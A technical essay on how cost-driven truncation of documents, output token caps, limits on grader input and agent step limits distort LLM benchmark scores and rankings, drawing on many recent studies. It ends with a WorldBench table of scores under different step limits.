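LongBench, ∞BENCH and MÖVE all cut documents to fit the models' input limits. Cost influenced other decisions in these projects. Bai, Lv and colleagues mention the price of human graders and API calls as a reason to score answers automatically. Dalerci and colleagues query their grading model only once per answer to save money. Zhang and colleagues spent about $5,000 on running GPT-4, but they say they truncated documents because the commercial models reject inputs above their limit.

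Evaluators still have to cut material that exceeds a model's context window. *CorpusQA* (2026) has questions about collections of up to 10 million tokens. At four million tokens and above, the researchers could not give the models the whole text, so they used retrieval or agents that take notes as they read.

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 state that they shortened a benchmark's documents to save money. *Budget-Aware Routing for Long Clinical Text* comes closest. It gives the price of input tokens as a reason to limit how much of each document a model reads, and examines which parts to keep within that limit. But it studies how hospitals might save money, so the shortening is itself what it tests. *Essential-Web v1.0* gives speed, which is closely related to cost, as the reason for its 30,000-character limit, but it used the limit for labelling data, not for testing models.

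Researchers who cite cost have usually cut something other than document length. *LEAPS* used 50 questions per dataset for paid API models and 300 for the others. *Lost in Context Compaction* used 40% of the original dataset, or 300 test cases, because long inputs to OpenAI's models were expensive. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) gives cost as one of two reasons for limiting output to 2,500 tokens.

Asking fewer questions is a sensible way to save money. Going from 300 questions to 50, at 128,000 tokens each, reduces total input as much as cutting every document to about 21,000 tokens, and the model still gets the complete text each time. Cost may also influence some document cuts that researchers attribute to something else or don't explain. Readers can at least compare the length limit with the smallest context window in the study, because a limit far below that window was chosen by the evaluator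 rather than forced by the models.

### Why large windows make cost more important

A small context window also limits the cost of an evaluation. At GPT-6 Astra's basic input price, a prompt of 4,000 tokens costs 4 cents, and 500 such prompts cost $20. A prompt that fills the model's input limit costs $18.44 at OpenAI's doubled rate for long requests, and 500 of them cost $9,220. Caching reduces the cost if many questions share a document, but not if each question has its own.

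Some models cost more per token once a request passes a certain length, which gives evaluators another reason to cut inputs at that point. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) lists rates for GPT-5.6 Sol that rise from $4 to $8 per million input tokens once a request exceeds 272,000 tokens. A prompt of 272,000 tokens therefore costs $1.09, and one of 273,000 costs $2.18. The rate for GPT-6 Astra rises at the same length, so an evaluator on a tight budget has good reason to cut inputs there, although the model accepts more than three times as much.

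## What shortening a document does to the score

Shortening a document can raise or lower a score. The score falls if the cut removes the passage with the answer, because the model then has to guess, but it can rise if the cut removes only text that was confusing the model. Most cuts do some of both, and readers can't tell from the final score how much each effect contributed.

### Evidence and distractors

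Arjmandi (2026), in *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, divides a document into signal, the smallest part that is enough to determine the correct answer, and distractor, which is everything else. *Feasibility Preservation under Monotone Retrieval Truncation* (2026) similarly defines a question in retrieval as still answerable if the remaining text contains at least one complete set of evidence for an answer. For example, a reader who has the sales figures for only one of two branches can't say which branch sold more.

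Hong, Troynikov and Huber, in *Context Rot*, use the word distractor more narrowly, for text on the right topic that almost answers the question. One of their questions is about the best writing advice someone got from a college classmate, and a distractor gives advice from a college professor. A single sentence like this lowered models' performance, and four lowered it further. They also asked 18 models about long chat histories, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did much better on the short version. But someone who already knew the answers had picked out those 300 tokens, and an ordinary truncation rule can't use the answers to decide what to keep.

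Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VELD-QA*, measured both effects on real PDF files by giving models either exactly the pages with the evidence or the three pages that a retriever ranked highest. When the three pages included all the evidence, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the evidence pages alone. When the retriever missed an evidence page, they scored 35 to 39 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, lost 25.9 points even when it had all the evidence, usually because it cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

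### A simple model of the expected score

If the evidence survives the cut with probability *p*, the expected score is

***p* × score with the full text + (1 − *p*) × score without the evidence**

Suppose a cut leaves the evidence intact for 40% of the questions, and a model without the evidence gets 25% right by guessing among four options. A model that scores 90% on full documents then falls to 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 25 = 51%, and one that scores 70% falls to 43%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 8. In general, if two models do equally well without the evidence, the cut multiplies the gap between them by the fraction of questions whose evidence survives, which is 0.4 here.

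A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. If the two models' errors are independent, about 30 questions are enough to make the original gap twice its standard error (the typical size of its random error). After the cut, this takes about 310 questions. Each question uses 60% fewer input tokens, but the evaluator needs about ten times as many questions, so being equally certain which model is better takes about four times as many input tokens.

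Many questions depend on several facts in different places. If a cut keeps a fraction *f* of the text and the *k* facts a question needs are placed independently, the probability that all of them survive is about *f* to the power *k*. Keeping half the text preserves one fact 50% of the time, two facts 25% of the time and three facts 12.5% of the time. For a question about the whole document, the probability that all the needed text survives is practically zero after any substantial cut.

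Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, measured how scores change when the evidence is cut from the input. They studied Laya, a small model that chooses between given options and by default reads at most 512 tokens. They placed a short passage containing the evidence at different points in longer documents and tested three versions of the model. When the evidence was within the part the model read, the versions scored 38.5%, 40.8% and 68.4%. When it was past the cutoff, they scored 26.4%, 27.2% and 27.2%. The gap between the highest and lowest scores therefore shrank from about 30 points to less than one.

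The same experiment shows that the formula is too simple, because evidence can survive in part. The best version scored 28% with none of the evidence tokens inside the window, 48% with 40% of them, and 76% with all of them.

A model's score without the evidence can also differ from the rate for random guessing. When Khan and T removed the evidence from questions about sentiment, the original version of Laya gave the same answer for 91% of the documents, so its score depended on how often that answer was right. With the evidence cut off, it scored 21% on sentiment and 42% on urgency, compared with 33% on both for random guessing among three options. Its confidence didn't indicate that the evidence was missing, averaging 0.57 with or without it. Laya is far smaller than a frontier model and the documents were artificial, so the exact figures won't apply to frontier models, but any model has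 to base its answer on something else when the evidence is missing.

### The early test on LongBench

In their 2023 LongBench paper, Bai and colleagues ran three models on the benchmark with inputs cut to 4,000 tokens, to 8,000 tokens and to each model's own maximum. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k and ChatGLM2-6B-32k scored higher when they received more text. The researchers concluded that these two models used the longer text and that the benchmark can't be solved from truncated documents. They did not report the same pattern for the third model, Vicuna-v1.5-7B-16k.

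Bai and colleagues also asked some of the questions without any document. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored 31.7 without the articles and 51.6 with them. The researchers suspect that models memorized Wikipedia during training. The version of Llama 2 with a 4,000-token window scored 25.5 without the articles and 25.4 with the truncated ones, so the truncated articles did not improve its score. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that combine up to four facts, it scored 9.8 without documents and 9.4 with them.

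Llama 2 might have failed because the cut removed the evidence or because the model couldn't use the evidence that was left. The retrieval results from the same paper suggest missing evidence was at least part of the problem. When the best retriever chose seven short passages for each question, Llama 2's score rose to 34.7 on HotpotQA and 17.3 on MuSiQue. With the same retriever, the HotpotQA score of GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, which could read far more of the articles, fell from 51.6 to 46.6.

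### Arjmandi's experiment

Arjmandi separated the two effects by shortening the same documents in two ways. One was middle truncation, and the other first identified the signal and then removed only distractor text. Both kept 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of each document. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

The main benchmark, BABILong, hides simple statements such as "Mary went to the kitchen" in the text of old books and asks where a person or an object is or was. A program can find the statements because they use a small fixed vocabulary. Arjmandi kept all of them and removed only text from the books, which serves as distractor text. The experiment used 240 questions, with scores from 0 to 1. The table's middle columns show scores after middle truncation, and its last column shows scores after removing only distractor text.

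| Model | Full text | 75% kept | 50% kept | 25% kept | 25% kept, all statements preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.921 | 0.700 | 0.537 | 0.308 | 0.950 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.717 | 0.562 | 0.438 | 0.283 | 0.733 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.333 | 0.258 | 0.221 | 0.158 | 0.429 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.129 | 0.092 | 0.058 | 0.279 |

Every question appeared in every condition, so Arjmandi could compare each model's result on a question with its result on the same question at full length. The comparison used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether such differences lean in one direction. All four models scored significantly lower when middle truncation kept 25%, even after a correction for multiple comparisons. When the statements were safe, Haiku gained 0.083 and Sonnet 0.104, both significant, while Opus and GPT-5.5 made small gains that were not significant.

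The gains for Haiku and Sonnet probably understate the benefit of removing distractors, because a quarter of the questions had no book text to remove. Arjmandi explains the flat result for Opus by saying that it was already at its ceiling, but this is doubtful. On questions that require two statements, Opus scored 0.90 when there was no book text and 0.40 when the input had 32,000 tokens. Removing three quarters of those longer inputs, with every statement kept, left it at 0.35. There was plenty of room for improvement, and the shorter text didn't help. (Each of these scores rests on only 20 questions.)

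Arjmandi repeated the comparison on three other benchmarks:

- **GraphWalks** gives the model a long list of connections between points and asks which points it can reach from a starting point in a certain number of steps. On 50 questions, keeping 25% by middle truncation lowered scores from between 0.58 and 0.70 to between 0.23 and 0.29. When the relevant connections stayed, no model changed significantly.
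- **MRCR** contains a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, and the model must reproduce one particular reply. Middle truncation to 25% cost Sonnet 0.655 and Opus 0.565. With the requests and replies preserved, Sonnet still lost 0.112, a small but significant loss that Arjmandi attributes to other parts of the conversation, and Opus lost an insignificant 0.060. Haiku's changes were not significant under either method. GPT-5.5 did not take part.
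- **Oolong** asks which label is the most or least common in a long list. Every item counts, so there is no distractor text to remove. Arjmandi worked out the correct answer again for each shortened list, and the three Claude models then scored about the same as before.

Recalculating the Oolong answers after items were removed prevented the damage to accuracy, so a shortened list can still make a fair question if the answer key changes with it. The original and recalculated answers differed for about a quarter of the questions at 25%. Arjmandi interprets the result as showing that removing items damages accuracy however it is done, but the scores don't support this.

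Middle truncation lowers scores mostly because it removes evidence needed to answer the question. At 25%, the requested MRCR reply survived in 26% of cases, and the surviving GraphWalks connections were enough to reach the correct answer in 26%. On BABILong, all the statements survived in only 0.8% of cases, but that figure exaggerates the loss because answering a question requires only one to three of them.

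Arjmandi is the study's only author, and all four benchmarks consist of artificial tasks in English. The method needs artificial tasks because a program can find the evidence in a generated text but usually not in a court decision. Typical inputs had about 7,000 tokens on BABILong and 68,000 on GraphWalks, far below the largest current context windows. Some smaller differences are also noise, since Haiku scored 0.582 and 0.538 in two runs on the same full GraphWalks texts. Noise of this size doesn't explain the large losses, which appeared on models from two companies.

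### How well the formula fits

If the formula is right and *p* and the score without evidence are the same for all models, plotting truncated scores against full scores should give a straight line with slope *p*. The BABILong results come close to this. The best-fitting lines have slopes of 0.79, 0.60 and 0.34 when 75%, 50% and 25% of the text remains, and no score is more than 0.03 from its line. The slopes are slightly higher than the fraction of text kept, roughly as expected for questions that need only a few of the statements. The results only weakly confirm the formula because they cover just four models.

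The lines also imply that the models scored close to zero without the evidence, whereas random guesses among the six possible locations would be right about 17% of the time. The models probably scored below that because they often replied that the text didn't contain the answer, which the scoring counts as wrong.

The gaps between models shrank, as the formula predicts. GPT-5.5 led Haiku by 0.725 on the full texts and by 0.250 on the texts cut to 25%. Its lead over Opus fell from 0.204 to 0.025, or six questions out of 240. The order of the four models stayed the same at every length. Sonnet's lead over Haiku shrank much less, from 0.137 to 0.100, so a single value of *p* doesn't describe every pair.

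The rule for several facts has mixed support. On MRCR, where one reply matters, survival was 74%, 52% and 26%, close to the fraction of text kept. For BABILong questions that need two statements, the rule predicts survival of 56%, 25% and 6%. On the versions without book text, Opus scored 0.90 at full length and then 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10 as the text was shortened, much better than predicted at the first two cuts. The two statements are not placed independently. A question about where something is now usually depends on the latest events, and middle truncation keeps the end of the story.

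GraphWalks fits the formula less well. The full evidence survived about as often with half the text (24%) as with a quarter (26%), yet Sonnet scored 0.386 with half and 0.273 with a quarter. The scoring gives partial credit for each correct point, so a model with half the connections can still earn some credit, and a cut lowers the score less than it would under all-or-nothing scoring.

### When every model gets the same cut

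People often defend truncation as fair because every model reads the same shortened text. This is right in some cases, most clearly when the cut leaves the evidence intact. *Grounded Revision vs. Prior Injection* (2026), a study of how models revise patent claims, shortened the examiner's reasoning in 80 of 100 cases. It then checked that the material it scored against came before the reasoning and remained complete in all 100 cases, so the cut gives no reason to doubt the comparison.

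The defence can also hold when much of the evidence is lost, if the evaluator only wants to know which model is better. When every model gets the same shortened text, *p* is the same for all of them, so their expected order doesn't change if they do equally well without the evidence. Arjmandi's BABILong results are an example. But a test like this doesn't show how large the gaps are on full documents, and two models that are far apart there may get nearly the same score on the shortened ones.

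If the models' scores differ without the evidence, their ranking can reverse. Suppose that without the evidence, the model that scores 90% on full documents usually admits that the answer is missing and gets 10%, while the 70% model always guesses and gets 35%. If the evidence survives shortening for 40% of the questions, the better model scores 42% and the worse one 49%. Hong and colleagues found such a difference between Claude models, which tended to withhold an answer when distractors made them uncertain, and GPT models, which often gave a confident wrong one. In the tests by Sourati and colleagues, scores without any document ranged from 11.6% to 21.4%. On DuReader, a set of Chinese questions in LongBench, GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored 17.1 without documents and Llama 2 scored 2.6.

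Models also differ in how much they gain from a shorter text. Sourati and colleagues compared three retrieved pages with the entire PDF, which the models read in batches if it had more than eight pages. Five of the nine models scored higher with the three pages, and three scored higher with the entire PDF. With the same retriever, the open model MUSE Glimmer 30B rose from 53.2% on the entire PDF to 66.4% on three pages, overtaking Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 56.0% to 59.4%. Most of the ranking was stable across conditions, but which of these two models scored higher depended on how much text the evaluator paid for. For GPT-5.4, reading the entire PDF cost about ten times as much as reading three pages.

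An equal limit can lower one system's score and leave another's unchanged. *ItColBERT* (Nello, 2026) compared search systems on long Italian documents. A traditional keyword method searched up to 12,000 characters of each document, while the new model processed only about the first 2,200. When Nello cut all the documents to 4,000 characters, the keyword method's score fell from 0.485 to 0.449, and the new model's stayed at 0.401. The keyword method's lead nearly halved because the new model had never processed the removed text.

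Benchmarks that shorten documents to fit each model's context window don't cut them equally for all models. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with documents of up to about 256,000 tokens. A reasoning model with a 128,000-token window therefore gets less than half of the longest documents, while a model with a million-token window gets all of them.

Truncation also turns some LongBench Pro tasks into different tests. One task asks the model to rank words by how often they occur in the whole document, and another asks for every spelling mistake. Cutting the document changes the correct answer, but the answer key stays the same. A model can therefore be marked wrong after counting perfectly in the remaining text, or marked right after a good guess. Giving every model the same shortened document doesn't fix this.

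Shortening a document can also change what the test measures. A long-document benchmark is supposed to measure whether a model can find and combine information across a long text. If an evaluator cuts a document from 128,000 tokens to 8,000, even the questions whose evidence survives no longer test this. The scores may still provide a good comparison of how models read 8,000 tokens, but they won't reflect a model's strength in reading long texts.

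If evaluators know where the evidence is in a document, they can calculate how much of it a cut would remove without paying for any model calls. Sourati and colleagues' annotators marked the supporting pages for nearly all of their 15,000 questions, so a short program could apply a proposed cut and count the questions whose supporting pages remain. The evaluators could then drop the other questions, or move the cut if too few are left.

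## Limits on answer length and on what the grader reads

An output cap is the largest number of tokens a model may generate in one call. The evaluator sets it in the request, and generation stops at that number, even in the middle of a sentence. The cap cuts off the end of any longer response, which is usually where the answer is. Limits on the grader's input can have a similar effect, because the grader may receive only part of a finished answer.

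### How a response runs out of room

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the small open model Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 school math problems in the GSM8K benchmark, changing only the cap.

| Output cap (tokens) | Responses that hit the cap | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

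A response that hits the cap can still be marked correct. With a cap of 256 tokens, only 40.8% of responses finished but 51.55% were correct, so at least a tenth of all responses were cut off and still counted as correct, presumably because the answer was already in the text.

Reasoning models need a much higher cap because they write out their reasoning before answering, and the cap usually covers both. When Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode and kept the cap at 256 tokens, every response used all 256 on reasoning, and accuracy was 8.4%. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how this happens in practice when evaluators copy a cap that was ample in an older test of models that didn't reason.

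OpenAI counts reasoning, the visible answer and formatting tokens towards one limit. If the reasoning uses it up, the API returns a response marked as incomplete, possibly without any visible text, and the evaluator still pays for the tokens. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first.

Capping a model's output doesn't make its reasoning more concise. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), lowering the cap for Qwen3-4B from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 cut its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 62.4% to 31.9%, and 93.3% of responses hit the cap. Versions of the model trained to reason briefly used about as many tokens as the capped model and stayed within 1.4 points of the original 62.4%.

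### What an unfinished response scores

Most evaluators count an unfinished response as wrong, which can lower some models' scores far more than others'. *TeXFix-Bench* (Venkateshmurthy, 2026) tests whether models can repair documents that no longer compile because the typesetting program stops with an error. The model must return the entire corrected source text, so a long document needs a long answer. The study collected 48,651 attempts from seven models for about $200, with answers capped at 4,096 tokens. Of these attempts, 2,258 hit the cap and counted as failures. Qwen3.7-max accounted for 830 of them, almost 12% of its attempts, and two DeepSeek models for another 1,159, while Grok 4.3, the highest scorer, had none.

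Venkateshmurthy reran 1,947 of the capped attempts with a limit of 16,384 tokens, and 77% produced a document that compiled. For Qwen, the most expensive model, the rerun covered only 519 of its 830 capped attempts, and 90% of those succeeded. Adding these successes raises Qwen's score from 56.1% to at least 62.7%, or to about 66.7% if the remaining attempts would succeed at the same rate. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score rises from 65.8% to 73.8%.

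Venkateshmurthy expects the ranking at the higher cap to "compress but not invert", with Grok still first at 84.2% and its lead over the affected models roughly halved. Adding each model's successes from the reruns does leave the order of all seven unchanged, although the last two, GLM-5.2 and Qwen, end up within about a point of each other. Grok's lead over Qwen and DeepSeek V4 Pro shrinks by about 40%, a little less than predicted. However, a higher cap doesn't fix every missing answer. Another 4,352 attempts had returned nothing, and 49 of GLM-5.2's capped attempts came back empty in the rerun.

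Even 32,768 tokens can be too few. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention certain statements. Two small Qwen models had 32,768 tokens per response for reasoning and answer together. In 17 of their 1,686 responses, they used all of it without giving a final answer, and the researchers counted these responses as wrong. That is only 1% of responses, but some requests asked for 17 judgments at once, so one unfinished response could lose all 17. In the main test of Qwen-3.5-4B, six of 123 responses ran out of tokens, and the model lost 102 of its 2,091 judgments this way, or nearly 5%.

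An evaluator can also try to extract an answer from the unfinished reasoning. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) compares forcing the model to answer immediately with passing the end of its reasoning to another model, Jev, which picks an answer. On questions cut off at 1,500 tokens, Jev's answers were 8.6 points more accurate than the forced ones. At 64,000 tokens, the overall difference was at most 0.1 points. Under a tight cap, the score therefore depends heavily on how the evaluator obtains the answer, and it may partly measure the second model's ability.

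For open-ended answers, the penalty for being cut off depends on the grader. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) compares the grades of 35 unfinished and 365 complete answers from an AI dental hygiene coach. One grading model, Qwen3.8-27B, gave the unfinished answers much lower marks for relevance (0.61 against 0.99), but GPT-6.1 Sol rated them slightly more complete than the finished ones (0.81 against 0.78). All the unfinished answers came from one model, so they may have differed in other ways. Even so, a grader that rates unfinished answers as more complete can't be relied on to penalise truncation.

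### Why equal caps aren't equal

Some models use up a token cap before they can answer, while others have plenty of room left under the same cap, mainly because they reason at different lengths. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports how often eight models hit a cap of 32,768 tokens. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, every model hit it in fewer than 1% of its responses. On harder problems from the AIME competition, the four reasoning models hit it 7% to 11% of the time, and the other four 0.3% to 7%.

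In extreme cases, raising the token limit doesn't prevent truncated answers. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort spent 30,000 to 61,000 tokens on reasoning in a single call and reached its 64,000-token limit before finishing the answer. When the researchers raised the limit, the reasoning grew to fill it. They switched Gemini to medium effort, where it outperformed both other models at high effort.

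Providers also define the allowance differently. OpenAI has one limit for everything, while Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes a separate reasoning budget within the overall cap. This budget is a target that the model can miss. If the model also reasons between tool calls, the budget can exceed the cap, because it then covers all the reasoning in a turn. Newer Claude models determine for each request whether and how long to reason, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the effort setting as soft guidance. An evaluator who sets the same cap for both companies' models therefore does not give them the same room to answer.

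Default settings can change how much of a token cap is left for the answer, even when the request stays the same. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, part of Amazon's cloud documentation, warns that a request that ran without reasoning on Claude Sonnet 4.6 will produce reasoning on Claude Sonnet 5, so an old cap leaves less space for the answer. Asking a provider to turn reasoning off doesn't always work either. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) checked the number of reasoning tokens and found eight model configurations for which the provider ignored the request. Differences between tokenizers affect output limits as well as input limits.

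Sometimes the caps differ between models. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) tested twelve models on questions about Indian financial regulation. To save money, the test program capped answers at between 200 and 2,048 tokens, depending on the provider, and set no explicit cap for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pall later reran the other eleven models with a cap of 512 tokens each. Ten scores moved by at most 4.2 points, some up and some down. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B gained 10.6 points even though its cap had fallen from 2,048 tokens to 512. The tighter cap is unlikely to have raised the score, and Pall doesn't settle on an explanation. The rerun also changed the provider or access route for five other models, and it stored complete answers where the original had kept only the first part of long ones.

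### Cuts to what the grader reads

The original program had saved at most 200, 300 or 500 characters of each answer. Pall's grading script then shortened the question to 600 characters, the reference answer to 300 and the model's answer to 500. These cuts saved no API fees, because the grading model, phi4-mini, ran on a local computer. Pall later removed the script's cuts and regraded the 449 rows in which they had shortened the reference answer or the model's answer. The grader changed 52 verdicts, 19 to correct and 33 to incorrect.

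Cutting an answer short can change its verdict in either direction. If the answer shows its calculation first, the cut can remove a correct figure at the end, but it can also remove a mistake. Some of the changes may be noise, since a grader can reach different verdicts on identical text, but probably not many. A recheck in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) reproduced 99.69% of a grading model's verdicts, although the grader and task differed from those in Pall's study, where almost 12% of the regraded verdicts changed. Pall's changes largely cancelled out, with a net effect of 14 verdicts among 4,128, so the overall accuracy would have shown little sign of the problem.

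*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 120 agent attempts. Two graders had first read shortened transcripts and tool results. When they read the full text, one changed eight verdicts (five to pass, three to fail) and the other changed five (four to pass, one to fail). The study's conclusions stayed the same.

If the grader's input has to be shortened, the evaluator should choose what to cut first. The scoring code in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* trims the problem statement first, then the model's answer, and the reference solution last. This order keeps the standard for judging the answer intact for as long as possible.

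Grading models have output caps as well. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), the grader's verdict came at the end of its response, where a cap of 4,096 tokens sometimes cut it off. To prevent this, the researchers used a fixed output format with a required field for the verdict.

An interrupted grader can also raise scores. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) studies models that accept or reject another model's solutions. On 29% of the problems in an initial run, a provider's limit on tokens per minute cut off one reviewer and left an empty review, which the program counted as acceptance. The researchers couldn't change the limit, so they showed the reviewer only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. After the change, the program could read every review in two of the set-ups, but 16% of the reviews in a third were still unreadable. A reviewer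 that sees only the end of a solution also can't check the earlier steps.

### Why evaluators still need a cap

A cap on response length lowers the most an evaluation can cost. A GPT-6 Astra response of the maximum length, 128,000 tokens, costs $6.40, so the output for 500 questions could cost up to $3,200. A cap of 16,384 tokens limits that to about $410. Most responses end well before the cap, so it often doesn't reduce accuracy and mainly limits spending on the few that would run longer.

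Some of the few responses that a length cap cuts off would never have produced an answer. For *For Your Eyes Only*, the researchers first ran models without a limit and found that successful attempts almost always ended well before 2,500 tokens. Longer attempts were consistently stuck in loops, repeatedly revising the same plan. The 2,500-token cap they chose was reasonable on this evidence, though they didn't test other values.

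A cap can also be part of the task. *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark for structured reasoning, treats finishing within 65,536 tokens as part of solving a problem. Its researchers add that dropping unfinished answers would remove exactly the cases in which their model had improved, because training had made it finish more often. Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure usable decisions from a single attempt, and for that purpose a response without a decision is likewise a failure. The argument for counting unfinished answers as failures is strongest when the cap resembles a limit that users would face, and weak when someone copied the cap from an older script.

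Raising a cap may also change very little. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) used a small model's success rate to label mathematics problems as hard. Raising the cap from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens reduced the share of responses that hit the cap from 9.6% to 3.2%, but the set of hard problems changed no more than it did between two runs with the same cap.

### Checking whether a cap matters

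The simplest check is to report what share of each model's responses hit the cap. If capped responses always count as wrong, this share also limits how much the cap can have cost. A model that scores *s* and hits the cap on a share *c* of the questions would have scored, apart from random variation between runs,

***s* ≤ score without the cap ≤ *s* + *c***

On TeXFix-Bench, this puts Qwen between 56.1% and 67.9% and DeepSeek V4 Pro between 65.8% and 76.6%. Neither could have matched Grok's 84.2%, even if every capped attempt had succeeded. But the ranges for Qwen and DeepSeek overlap, so we can't tell from the shares alone which of the two is better.

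Rerunning the capped responses at a higher cap narrows the range and is often cheap. On TeXFix-Bench, capped responses made up less than 5% of all attempts. The evaluator should publish both results. *CleanScore* (2026), an audit of benchmarks, did this after two Qwen models hit a 320-token cap on 41% and 30% of the GSM8K questions. Before rerunning the models with 768 tokens, the researchers recorded the change and committed to reporting the new result beside the original. They also changed how the program recognised answers, so the rerun doesn't isolate the effect of the cap.

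An average across models or benchmarks can hide the problem, as the difference between MATH-500 and AIME shows. Verma recommends reporting the cap, the distribution of response lengths, the share of responses that hit the cap and the conditions that stop generation. To choose a cap, Verma suggests raising it on a separate sample of questions until almost no responses hit it and the score stops rising. *DiffAdapt* (2025) uses a quicker method, a trial run with a high cap of about 32,000 tokens. Qwen3-4B's longest responses in that run were about 1,500 tokens on GSM8K and 18,000 on AIME, so a cap that is more than enough for one mathematics test can be far too low for another.

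## Limits on turns, tool calls and time

An output cap ends a single response, but an agent's attempt at a task consists of many responses, so evaluators usually limit the whole attempt as well. The limit keeps one stuck agent from using up the money for the rest of the test, but it can also stop an agent that was about to finish. When researchers have varied such limits, the results have ranged from almost no effect to a different ranking.

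### How a run ends

A run ends normally when the agent declares the task finished. Otherwise the scaffold has to end it, most often after a maximum number of turns. A limit on tool calls differs from a limit on turns because some models can request several calls in one turn. Under a time limit, the result depends partly on how fast the provider responds. In one hour, an agent that needs 30 seconds per turn gets 120 turns, and one that needs a minute gets 60. How much an agent can do under a money limit depends on prices and cache discounts. A run can also stop because its history no longer fits into the context window.

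Benchmarks often combine several stopping rules. *WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 1,600 office tasks in seven languages and stops an agent after 30 steps, or earlier if it repeats the same action five times in a row. *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also stops an agent once it has wasted so many calls that it can no longer finish within the limit. This saves money and doesn't affect the score, since the run would have failed anyway.

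What counts as a step varies between evaluations. WorldBench counts switching from the spreadsheet program to the email program as a step. *SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), where agents build and rearrange 3D scenes, ran Claude Sonnet 5 with the same step limits in its own scaffold and in Claude Code. The model scored 39.5 overall in the paper's scaffold and 34.6 in Claude Code. On one task, arranging furniture to match several photographs, the scores were 64.0 and 43.5. The researchers warn that an equal step limit doesn't guarantee an equal number of actions, because the two programs package image reading, editing and checking differently. The instructions to the model also differed, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from how each program counts steps.

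Evaluations often don't tell agents their limit. ToolBottleneckBench instructs the agent not to waste its call budget but doesn't give its size. WorldBench numbers the steps the agent has taken but doesn't mention the limit of 30. Without knowing the limit, an agent can't judge when to skip a last check and submit what it has.

Hitting a limit matters less if unfinished work can still earn credit. WorldBench grades the files as the agent left them, so an agent that did everything except declare the task finished can pass. SceneActBench also scores the last state of the scene, and gives partial credit for objects close to the right place. ToolBottleneckBench, by contrast, counts every run that exceeds a limit as a failure. *EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on chains of questions about scientific papers, gives an agent that has run out of steps one extra response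 to summarise its findings and answer. This adds little to the cost of a run and replaces a missing answer with the agent's best guess.

### Continuing with a summary

Compaction lets an agent work for longer than its context window would otherwise allow. The scaffold asks a model to summarise the earlier part of the history, then replaces that part with the summary. The agent continues until it finishes or reaches some other limit.

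Compaction also reduces rereading. Suppose an agent adds 2,000 tokens per turn, and the scaffold replaces the history with a 10,000-token summary whenever it reaches 100,000 tokens. Over 100 turns, the model reads about 5.4 million tokens, including those it reads to write the two summaries, compared with 10.1 million without compaction. At $5 per million input tokens and with the caching discounts described earlier, the bill falls from $6.20 to about $4.40. The saving in money is proportionally smaller than the saving in tokens because the model has to write each summary and the provider has to store it as new text.

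The summary may leave out something the agent needs later, such as an exact figure or the name of a file it has already checked. The agent then has to use up turns looking it up again or carry on without it. EpiBench offers indirect evidence that this matters. It switches off all tools for the last question in each chain, so the agent has to rely on the material it has collected. When Dong and colleagues left the tools on, success rates rose substantially. EpiBench stores the collected material instead of summarising it, so this wasn't a test of compaction, but agents did benefit from being able to look things up again.

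Compaction is one of the settings that evaluators need to hold constant or report for scores to be comparable. Two scaffolds may both allow 200 turns, but if only one compacts the history, an agent in the other may run out of context long before turn 200.

### What happens when the limit rises

Ranaldi and colleagues reran WorldBench with limits from 10 to 50 steps. The scores are percentages of tasks the agent completed without damaging other files. The second column shows how often each model reached the standard limit of 30 steps.

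| Model | Reached 30 steps | Score at 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 38.4 | 47.1 | 49.2 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 27.3 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 39.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25% | 21.6 | 31.5 | 34.6 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34% | 13.2 | 21.0 | 24.1 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 6.1 | 10.4 | 12.5 | 13.7 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 58% | 5.2 | 8.9 | 10.8 | 11.9 |

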